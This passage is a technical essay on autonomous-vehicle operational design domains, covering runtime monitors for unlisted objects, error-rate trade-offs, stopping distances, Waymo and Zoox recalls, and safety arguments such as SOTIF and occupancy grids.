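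A monitor that checks whether the perception system's label for each object is on the list L can never raise an alarm if the developers trained the system to recognise exactly the types on L, because every label it produces is then on L. For example, the system may label the mattress "car", which passes the check.

| Limit | What the monitor compares | A typical way to miss an exit |
|---|---|---|
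| Geofence | Measured position with a map | The map is out of date |
| Rainfall | Measured rain with a threshold | The average rises too slowly |
| Object types | A label with a list | The system gives an unlisted object a listed label |

Of these three limits, only the one on object types requires the perception system to recognise that an object fits none of its categories. A position sensor can be inaccurate, but it can detect that the car is outside a boundary without a new category.

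### Faults that shrink the ODD

A vehicle can also become less capable while the road stays the same. To account for this, in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed the restricted operational domain (ROD), the part of the ODD that the vehicle can still handle with its current faults. Suppose a car's ODD includes both day and night, and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fails one night. If the cameras alone are good enough only in daylight, the car is now outside its ROD, although it is still inside its ODD.

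Nolte and colleagues describe the design as two layers, one that drives and one that supervises. In the supervising layer, health monitors report the system's state to an ROD manager, which works out the resulting restrictions. An ROD monitor then checks whether the vehicle is operating within them. A supervisor uses the result to select a mode of operation, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Colwell reports implementing the approach to show that it is viable. Colwell calls the proof of concept promising and says it moved the university's research vehicle closer to Level 4. This is evidence that engineers can build such a system, but it doesn't establish how often the system would fail to detect that the vehicle had left its ODD.

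The ROD is useful for lists of objects because it can shorten the list after a fault. If the lidar fails, the car may no longer detect a lost tyre at night, and an ROD manager could take tyres off the list until somebody repairs the sensor. But this process starts with a fault inside the vehicle. A mattress on the road does not damage a sensor or crash a program, so the health monitors would detect no fault.

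### Monitors that learn from failures

Developers need to know the conditions in which a system works to write its ODD description, and with a neural network they often do not know them. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, another Waterloo thesis, criticises existing work for lacking a general monitoring strategy for systems based on machine learning. One approach is to run the system many times in a simulator, record when it fails, and train a second program to predict the failures from the surroundings.

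Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, tried this on a taxiing aircraft. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, a neural network, estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline using images from a wing-mounted camera. A controller steered by that estimate and had to bring the aircraft within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and keep it there. Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and used the results to train a decision tree, a program that classifies cases through a series of simple questions. Its inputs were the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position.

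This monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. The shadow disturbed the network's estimates, possibly because the training images had not covered such conditions. A learned monitor can therefore reveal a limit that is missing from the ODD description.

Even with the monitor running, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet from the runway's start. Long black skid marks covered the centreline there, and the monitor had no input for them. Torfah and colleagues added that input and trained a second monitor. After the aircraft had spent ten time steps over the marks, the new monitor raised an alarm and switched to a safe controller, a simple imitation of human control, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor switched back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed the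 marks.

The researchers found that the monitor needed an input for skid marks by noticing where the aircraft went wrong. A motorway monitor without an input for mattresses would also need someone to notice where the vehicle went wrong. Skid marks are familiar and build up where aircraft land, so one correction stays useful for a long time. A correction for mattresses may be less useful, because the next object to fall off a lorry may have little in common with a mattress.

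A monitor for TaxiNet can use the weather and the time, but Torfah and colleagues also suggest that it might be better not to use the camera's images or the network's own output, because a monitor should rely on trustworthy data. A car can follow this advice for rain and position, which it measures with separate instruments. It can't easily do so for an object's type, because the cameras, radar and lidar that observe the object also feed the perception system that the monitor is supposed to check.

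*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, by Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to a car with several controllers. Each might be a lane-keeping network trained on different images, so that one is better in rain and another at night. The monitor observes the context ξ, which may include weather, time of day and road features, and estimates how likely each controller c is to violate the safety requirement:

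P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ)

Here θ_c is a set of weights learned from earlier runs, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. If the estimates for a wet night are 4 per cent for one controller and 1 per cent for another, the monitor selects the second. If no controller can be trusted, the monitor switches to a verified fail-safe controller, which is slower or less efficient. In two simulated driving scenarios, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report significant improvements in safety and performance over methods that ignore the context.

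They also prove a bound on the monitor's regret, which is the largest difference, over all contexts, between the probability of a violation under the monitor's choice and under the best possible choice. But both choices depend only on ξ, so if ξ has no entry for a mattress, the regret can be zero even when the car hits a mattress.

False alarms can be a problem even with a familiar obstacle. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, Cluitmans (2025) simulated a car that had to avoid a parked car. In simple scenes, the learned monitors kept collisions very rare and raised alarms at a stable rate. In more complex scenes, they overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training runs, and the alarm rate became very high compared with the collision rate. Cluitmans concludes that complex scenes need a different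 kind of classifier, but a student project with one obstacle is weak evidence against learned monitors in general.

### Recognising that no category fits

To detect unlisted objects, a monitor needs more than the final label. Many classifiers first give each type i a score zᵢ and then convert the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the types are car, lorry, motorcycle and pedestrian, and a mattress receives the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0. The share for "car" is then 61 per cent. A simple monitor that flags an object as unknown when its largest share is below, say, 70 per cent would flag this mattress. But a white mattress leaning against the crash barrier may look more like the back of a van. If its score for "car" rises to 4 and the other scores stay the same, the share for "car" becomes 92 per cent, and the monitor does not flag it.

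The shares measure how well "car" fits compared with the other three types, not whether any of the four fits well. Other monitors measure how far an object lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. This can help, but a listed object, such as a lorry carrying half a wooden house, may also be far from those examples.

Research on this problem is often called out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards incorrect predictions, rather than by how well it detects such inputs. In experiments on popular datasets, very good detection scores could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those scores did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

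A monitor that reacts only to unfamiliar objects would raise a needless alarm for a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, because the prediction "pedestrian" is still correct. It might also raise no alarm when the network misses a cyclist in low sun, because the cyclist may be familiar. To enforce a closed list, however, the monitor must also catch every unlisted object, even one that the car would have mislabeled but braked for anyway.

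The usefulness of such a monitor depends on two error rates. The miss rate is the share of unlisted objects that it accepts as listed, and the false alarm rate is the share of listed objects that it flags as unlisted. Changing the threshold usually lowers one and raises the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets 50 listed objects per kilometre and one unlisted object every 1,000 kilometres.

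| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 km | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 1% | 0.95 | 500 |
| Cautious about alarms | 40% | 0.01% | 0.6 | 5 |

At the sensitive setting, the car raises a false alarm every two kilometres. If each alarm led to a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car would be unusable, and its repeated stops would endanger the traffic behind. The other setting still produces about eight false alarms for each correct one, and the monitor misses two in five unlisted objects. False alarms are frequent at both settings, despite the low rates per object, because the car passes 50,000 listed objects in 1,000 kilometres.

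The car can improve on these figures by observing an object over many camera frames and waiting for several alarms before it reacts. This removes errors caused by brief glare or a blurred frame. It helps less if the network makes the same mistake in every frame, and the car gets closer to the object while it waits.

Torfah and colleagues trained their monitors to err on the side of false alarms, which reduced the number of dangerous situations the monitors missed. This makes sense when the safe controller can keep the aircraft taxiing. The researchers also warn that people tend to disregard a monitor that raises too many alarms. On a motorway, the harm from a false alarm depends on the vehicle's response, since a slight reduction in speed is much easier to tolerate than a stop in the lane.

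### A monitor has a design specification too

Better sensors and more training data would reduce both error rates, but Connected Places Catapult gives a reason to expect that some exits from the ODD will always go undetected. When a vehicle reaches the limit of its ODD, the ADS either detects this and reaches a suitable fallback condition, or fails to detect it and may behave unexpectedly. A monitor is meant to prevent the second outcome, but it has its own design specification and may miss an event outside it. Adding another monitor to check the first would not solve the problem, because the new one would also have a specification.

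The Catapult gives the example of an asteroid landing on a highway. It argues that a reasonable regulator is unlikely to demand that every vehicle recognise this as a departure from the ODD. The regulator should instead find out how much risk remains, perhaps from the manufacturer's safety case, and decide whether to accept it.

The asteroid example makes the remaining risk seem easier to accept than it is. Nobody would refuse approval because of asteroids, but loads fall off lorries often enough for the United Nations to treat them as very likely events in its rules on automated lane keeping. The Catapult's argument shows that some risk remains, but not how large it is. With the invented rates above, the car would fail to recognise an unlisted object once every 20,000 kilometres at the sensitive setting and once every 2,500 kilometres at the less sensitive one. Not every failure would cause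 a crash, but a regulator would need these rates, measured on real roads, before accepting the risk.

The Catapult also expects that regulators may require a certain level of performance outside the ODD, which would be sensible for objects the ODD does not list.

### Sixty metres or half an hour

Even a correct alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. With the reaction time t included, the stopping distance becomes

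d = v·t + v² / 2a,

with speed v and deceleration a as before. Take a car at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². It travels 13.9 metres before the brakes act and another 64.3 metres while braking, about 78 metres in all.

Suppose the monitor detects at 60 metres that the object ahead is not on the list. After the reaction time, the car has 46 metres left for braking, and it reaches the object at about 53 km/h. It could swerve if the next lane is free, and braking would make an impact less severe, but the car cannot complete the stop that an MRC requires before it reaches the object. To stop within 60 metres, it would have had to be travelling at no more than 86 km/h when the monitor raised the alarm.

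Cluitmans also notes that a simulated car can crash while braking even if the alarm came in time by the monitor's definition. The thesis therefore counts collisions as well as wrong predictions.

A car travels much farther before stopping if the response is slower. It would cover 278 metres while a driver took ten seconds to look up and take over. Nolte and colleagues note that tactical decisions, such as choosing another lane, can involve delays of seconds. With a delay of two seconds instead of half a second, the car needs 120 metres to stop. They conclude that a vehicle should be able to adapt its tactical decisions to its remaining capabilities, but may also need a separate fallback layer that reacts much faster to critical errors.

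A car that brakes as soon as it detects anything solid in its lane does not have to wait for the monitor. If it detects the mattress at 120 metres and brakes at once, it stops about 42 metres short of it, whether or not the monitor has determined by then that the mattress is not on the list.

The monitor has much more time to respond to a forecast storm. Suppose a weather service expects rain above the ODD limit to reach the motorway in half an hour. At 100 km/h the car can cover 50 kilometres before then, which is enough to reach an exit or a service area on most motorways. A Level 3 system could instead give the driver ample time to take over. If the storm arrives ten minutes early, the car can still cover 33 kilometres first. An operator who sees the forecast before departure can cancel the trip, which is why a limit on rain can belong to a "reasonable" ODD.

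The car also loses its abilities gradually as the rain increases. If the limit is 10 mm/h, a car in 11 mm/h of rain is outside the ODD, but its cameras probably work almost as well as they did a minute earlier, so it can slow down and continue to a safe place to stop. A developer can gain more time by setting the limit lower than the sensors require. Object types allow no similar margin, because an unlisted object such as a mattress is outside the ODD from the moment the car meets it.

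## What geofenced fleets have met on the road

Driverless taxi services offer a practical test of how far ODD limits control what a vehicle meets. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, run Level 4 vehicles in mapped parts of American cities. When such a vehicle has a safety defect, the company files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company usually fixes the defect by sending out new software, often before it files the report.

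Each report gives the number of affected vehicles, the known incidents and the remedy, in the company's own words. The reports do not reproduce the ODD description, but the company had chosen the areas where the vehicles were driving themselves, so it presumably counted those places and conditions as inside the ODD.

### A pickup facing backwards, a pole and a chain

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, angled so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle came up from behind and hit the pickup, apparently after mispredicting its movement. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles, all of which had new software by 12 January 2024.

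Any list of object types for Phoenix would include pickups and tow trucks, but the system mishandled their arrangement. Developers could add "pickup towed at an angle", but 50 object types already form 1,225 possible pairs, before counting the ways two objects can be attached. Waymo calls such a combination "exceptionally rare" without giving a rate. Its vehicles still hit a pickup towed this way twice, because they shared the same streets and software.

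The next recall concerned a wooden utility pole, which stays where it is, so a survey of the area could have found it. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo vehicle hit one while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The vehicle was on its way to a passenger, according to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, and the poles on both sides of the alley stood level with the road, with no kerb. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo gives four conditions that had to coincide:

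1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the vehicle would have avoided anyway.

Waymo does not define the damage score, which is presumably an estimate of the harm a collision would do. With such an estimate, a car can drive through a plastic bag without first identifying it, so the score is one way to operate without a complete list of object types. In the alley, the estimate was wrong about a pole, a very ordinary object. As a remedy, Waymo updated the software on all 672 vehicles and added hard edges near poles to the map, but it did not exclude alleys from the ODD.

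Waymo vehicles also hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, 7 cited by NHTSA and 9 more disclosed by Waymo. None involved injuries. Waymo attributes the collisions to the way its system detected the barriers or responded to them. Its engineers had identified the weakness before NHTSA opened an investigation, and the company says that new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

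NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites NHTSA's figure that Waymo's vehicles passed 100 million miles in July 2025. All 16 collisions happened before then, which gives a rough rate of more than one collision with a barrier of this kind every 6.25 million miles (10 million kilometres). Nobody outside the company knows how many chains and gates the vehicles met and stopped for.

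Waymo describes the objects in these two recalls as "pole-like permanent objects" and "gate-like roadway barriers". Such categories are easy to name after the collisions, but an outsider cannot tell whether the developers had an entry for a chain across a road before a vehicle hit one. The cases therefore do not refute strict closure for whatever list Waymo used, but they show that a vehicle can still hit an object that is familiar to people and fixed in place inside a mapped area.

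### School buses after a software update

All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles were stopping for such buses but then driving on too early. Waymo clearly knew about this type of object, since it had designed its system to stay out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. After the update, a car waiting behind or beside a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

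A system can therefore meet a requirement for every type on L in July and fail it in September, although neither the list nor the ODD has changed. Testers would have to repeat every test for each release.

Waymo completed the software remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after it was completed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also includes Waymo's response that it has significantly improved the vehicles' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026.

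A narrower ODD might have worked better here. The Austin, Texas, school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). School buses run on a timetable, so this limit would have prevented most encounters with them, leaving mainly those with late buses and buses on field trips. It would also have shut down the service for more than eight hours of each school day. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

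A similar limit in Santa Monica, California, would have prevented a more serious incident. On 23 January 2026, during morning school drop-off, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* places the collision within two blocks of an elementary school, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Every list of road users includes children, but the SUV hid this child until shortly before the collision.

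### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo began to respond to some failures by changing the ODD. On 20 April an unoccupied vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove into it. On the same day, Waymo narrowed what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls the "approved scope of operation". It used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report.

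PAS 1883 has a term for a flooded road surface, which a manufacturer could have used to exclude floods. Waymo had to use conditions it could check in advance, such as a forecast of heavy rain over a low-lying road, and these don't cover a flood that nobody predicted. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its vehicles were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the limits introduced in April had not been enough.

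Construction zones on freeways (motorways) were a longer-lasting problem. In April, six vehicles in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says its system failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

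Between 1 October and 9 November, 11 Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating scope to reduce its vehicles' exposure to closures, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. The other eight incidents happened in the 37 days up to 6 November. These figures give no evidence that the rate fell after the change, but they are too small to show that it rose.

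On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). A freeway ban keeps the vehicles out of closed freeway lanes by keeping them off freeways entirely. It could also change the length and cost of rides, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

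The DMV had cited another incident, in which police cars on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic and a Waymo vehicle tried to pass them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo vehicle to slow it down. Police cars are a familiar type of object, but the vehicle mishandled an instruction that the police gave by the way they drove.

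A second recall in November concerned hand signals. A Waymo vehicle had followed a traffic officer's directions, but it had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, gives a figure of 4,488 vehicles for each of the November recalls, consistent with Infobae's figure of about 4,500 for the closed-lane recall.

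### Three narrower ODDs in nine recalls

Zoox had a comparable recall in July 2026 because its software might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly where emergency crews were at work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 105, and Campbell's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (2026) describes it as a software recall. Smoke is hard to classify in a list of objects, because one engineer may count it as an object to avoid and another as a condition, like fog, that limits what the sensors can detect.

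With this case, there are nine recalls that concern a particular object or scene.

| Year | Object or scene | Vehicles | Known collisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Pickup towed backwards | 444 | 2 | Software |
| 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | 1 | Software and map |
| 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | 16 | Software |
| 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 0 | Software |
| 2026 | Flooded fast roads | 3,791 | None reported | Narrower ODD, final remedy pending at filing |
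| 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | None reported | Narrower ODD for some weeks, then software |
| 2026 | Heavy smoke (Zoox) | 105 | None reported | Software |
| 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | About 4,500 | 0 | No freeways, final remedy pending |
| 2026 | Officer's hand signals | About 4,500 | 1 | Software |

The table leaves out recalls over a vehicle's general driving. For example, Zoox recalled some vehicles for braking hard unnecessarily and others for crossing lane lines near intersections, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes. Zoox updated the software to address both problems.

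Waymo narrowed the ODD in three of the nine cases, each time as a temporary measure while it worked on another. Narrowing the ODD was faster than changing the software. Waymo restricted driving on the flooded roads on the day of the incident, while the first new software after the pole collision took eight days, and the software for chains and gates took almost two years from the first cited collision.

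In all three cases, the hazard was tied to a class of road, and for the floods, also to the weather. An operator can set such a limit with a map or a forecast. None of the recalls over a single kind of object led to a narrower ODD, and it is hard to imagine what the limit would have been. Pickups towed at an angle can appear in any district or season, and gates and poles are found throughout a city.

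### Crash rates without a closed list

None of this means that the fleets are unsafe overall. Waymo says its own data, covering 170 million driverless miles, show that its vehicles are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). In November 2026 the company claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

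All these figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in them. They compare its vehicles with human drivers, in some cases those in the cities where it operates. NPR reported in December 2025 that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Even if the true reduction in injury crashes were half what Waymo claims, it would still be 41 per cent.

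The ODD could explain part of the difference, because a fleet that does not drive in storms avoids some of the most dangerous driving. Suppose that human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles overall, but only 3 on the roads and in the weather where the fleet operates, and that the fleet has 0.6. In this invented example, the fleet has 85 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers overall and 80 per cent fewer than human drivers inside the same ODD, so the choice of comparison group changes the result by five percentage points. For the ODD alone to explain a thirteenfold difference, human drivers would have to be thirteen times safer inside it than they are on average, which is hard to believe of ordinary city streets.

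These rates are good evidence that a fleet can be safe in a restricted ODD without strict closure, or at least without anyone having demonstrated closure. The vehicles mishandled buses, barriers and floodwater, but on the company's figures they injured far fewer people over the same years than human drivers would have. Both can be true because few of these failures were injury crashes. The first 19 collisions in the table injured nobody.

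For the same reason, a fleet may have a low injury rate despite a danger that has not yet injured anyone. The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways although the company reported no collisions in the closed lanes. A car driving at speed past construction workers can miss them many times before it hits one. The overall rate is also weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and began its freeway service in California only that November.

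### Encounters that nobody reports

A standing order requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but a car that stops in time for a ladder has no crash to report. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unlisted objects in a year, stops for 990, drives over 8 without damage and crashes into 2. Strict closure has failed 1,000 times, but the public record contains at most two of those cases. We cannot use such a record to test strict closure or reduced exposure, because both concern encounters, and most encounters are not recorded anywhere outside the company.

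Publicity also affects which cases become known. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report of a single incident in Atlanta. The agency thought there had very likely been others, because Waymo's vehicles were covering 2 million miles a week. Meanwhile, the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents of its own. Waymo's engineers traced the fault back to an event on 22 September 2025 that led to no citation and was detected only by the company's own monitoring.

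Every object in the nine recalls is familiar, but that is weak evidence that a long enough list of object types would cover everything the vehicles meet. A recall requires a defect that engineers can describe and correct. Colliding with chains is such a defect, because vehicles meet chains repeatedly. If a car hits a garden trampoline once, the company may file a crash report, improve its software in the ordinary way and never mention trampolines in a recall. Familiar objects would therefore dominate the recalls even if the vehicles also met strange ones regularly.

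Public descriptions of Waymo's ODD are too coarse to show whether some incidents happened inside it. On 5 November 2026, for example, three vehicles entered a construction closure on US Route 101. A list of the cities with freeway rides is enough to establish that the freeway was in the ODD, but not whether a lane was still in it once workers had put out the cones. If the lane was still in the ODD, the vehicles mishandled a situation they were designed for, and Waymo needs to improve how they drive around roadworks. If it was not, the vehicles had left their ODD without detecting it, which is a failure of monitoring.

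## Safety arguments that do not need a closed set of objects

Waymo's vehicles drove into the closed part of Route 101, and this was equally dangerous whether or not the ODD still included that part. Many safety engineers would say that an ODD is meant to state where and in what conditions a company has shown that its system works, not to list what a vehicle meets. On their view, the system must cope with whatever turns up within the ODD.

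*Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, partly supports this view. Hawkins derives ODD limits from the vehicle's weaknesses. For example, the description needs to cover lighting because cameras may work poorly in low sun, and the road surface because ice lengthens the stopping distance. Like ASAM, Hawkins does not treat any ODD vocabulary as complete, and recommends starting with a coarse description and refining it throughout the system's life. But Hawkins also wants the ODD to define all the conditions that might affect safe behaviour, which could include an object that confuses the perception system.

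European law separates objects from ODD conditions more clearly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists ODD conditions that a system must recognise. These include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area, but no types of object. Objects fall under a separate duty to detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving within the ODD. The examples given range from wheelchair users to lost cargo and are explicitly not exhaustive.

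### Unknown scenarios before and after release

The main standard for this approach is ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise without any component fault, such as a working camera whose software mistakes a mattress for a shadow. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) summarises a draft of the standard, which divides scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers try to reduce the known unsafe scenarios and to discover as many new unsafe ones as their effort allows. If a test drive reveals the problem with the mattress, that scenario moves from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and a successful repair makes it known safe.

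SOTIF also describes how a weakness leads to harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024), illustrates this with a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. The neural network was not trained on any similar sign, so it fails to recognise this one and the car drives on. If the network instead classifies it as another sign that also means stop, the car stops and there is no hazard. A safety argument can therefore allow wrong labels as long as the resulting behaviour is safe.

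Abrecht and colleagues report that clause 11 of the standard requires developers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field, both to check the estimate of residual risk and to find new risks as the surroundings change.

Developers can estimate this risk without describing the scenarios by counting the harm that occurs, whatever caused it. As an indicative figure for bringing a system to market, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may use other measures. By the earlier Poisson formula, the probability of no deaths in T hours is e^(−rT), where r is the rate per hour. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, a fleet without any deaths needs

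T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r,

or about 30 million hours for this figure. A fleet of 5,000 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take 500 days. A company cannot do this before release, and any major software update during that time would cast doubt on the earlier hours. It has to argue from simulations, near misses and minor crashes, and then check its conclusion in service.

A different calculation estimates how incomplete a list of types is. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has recorded n loose objects, and n₁ types appear exactly once in the record. The chance that the next object belongs to a type not yet recorded is then roughly

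P(new type) ≈ n₁ / n.

If 60 types appear only once among 20,000 recorded objects, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next object is of a new type is 0.3 per cent. The estimate assumes that future objects come from the same mixture as past ones, so it would not have predicted the arrival of rental e-scooters. Somebody also has to sort the objects into types. But developers can keep updating the estimate, even though they cannot establish whether their list of types is complete.

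### Two concerns from Bosch

Abrecht and colleagues identify fourteen safety concerns about neural networks for perception, one of which is the "highly limited specifiability" of the ODD. An abstract description of an intersection can list its lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. A description detailed enough for a camera-based system would also have to include the lighting and the colour and texture of everything in view. The combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine the full set of relevant properties.

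They therefore use the ODD as a plan for collecting data. A team records on real roads in many places and conditions, so that the recordings also contain details nobody specified. For example, a team that records wet motorways at dusk will, after enough driving, also record some cargo that has fallen from vehicles. Such unplanned recordings are much less likely on a test track or in a simulation, where somebody has to put each object in place.

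Their other concern about the ODD is insufficient coverage. In any finite data set, some types of object appear so rarely that the detector may recognise them less accurately than common ones. But rare events can matter as much as frequent ones. Suppose a car meets one hazard every 10 million km, with a 10 per cent chance that somebody dies, and another every 100,000 km, with a 0.1 per cent chance. Both lead to one death per 100 million km, but the recordings will contain a hundred times as many examples of the second.

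Abrecht and colleagues accept that a gap between the data and the road will always remain. They ask developers to analyse it, reduce it, and argue that the remaining unknowns add acceptably little risk. The paper supports the case against relying on a complete specification. However, it organises the problem without measuring the gap, so it does not show that any particular system is safe.

### Avoiding whatever occupies the lane

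A car can avoid a mattress without having a category for it. The perception requirement then applies to every place in the car's path instead of every type of object:

for every cell c on the planned path, if something solid occupies c, the vehicle stops or steers away before reaching c.

A cell is a small piece of the space ahead of the vehicle. A path 3 metres wide and 80 metres long contains 6,000 cells if each is 20 centimetres square. The requirement therefore applies to a finite set of cells, which stays the same whatever objects are in the path.

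Engineers call such a map an occupancy grid. For each cell, the system keeps an estimate of the odds that something is there and updates it with every sensor reading:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | empty)

Suppose the odds that a cell is occupied start at 1 to 1, and a laser return has a probability of 70 per cent when the cell is occupied and 30 per cent when it is empty. One return raises the odds to 7 to 3, and three independent returns raise them to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. The calculation does not require identifying the object, for example as a mattress.

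Whether the pulses come back does depend on the object. In a hypothetical lidar, the rows of pulses are 0.1 degrees apart. At 100 metres the rows are 17 centimetres apart, so at least one hits a mattress 20 centimetres thick. The car from the earlier braking example needs 78 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so it can stop before reaching the mattress. A fire hose 7 centimetres thick is certain to be hit only within about 40 metres, and the car can stop in that distance only from 69 km/h or less. In practice a single hit would rarely be enough, so the lidar would detect both objects at shorter distances than these.

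Testers still need a sample of objects, but they can choose it by size, shape and reflectivity. A test with a dark foam block 20 centimetres high provides some evidence about tyres, suitcases and dead badgers, whereas a test with motorcycles provides little about mattresses. This advantage over a catch-all "other" class is smaller if a neural network estimates occupancy from camera images, because the network may again do worse on shapes missing from its training data. The grid also has to represent hazards that are not solid objects, such as holes in the road and floodwater, which can look like a flat surface.

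EU law has had a rule of this kind since March 2026 for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles on their trajectory. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop in front of the object and continue once the path is clear.

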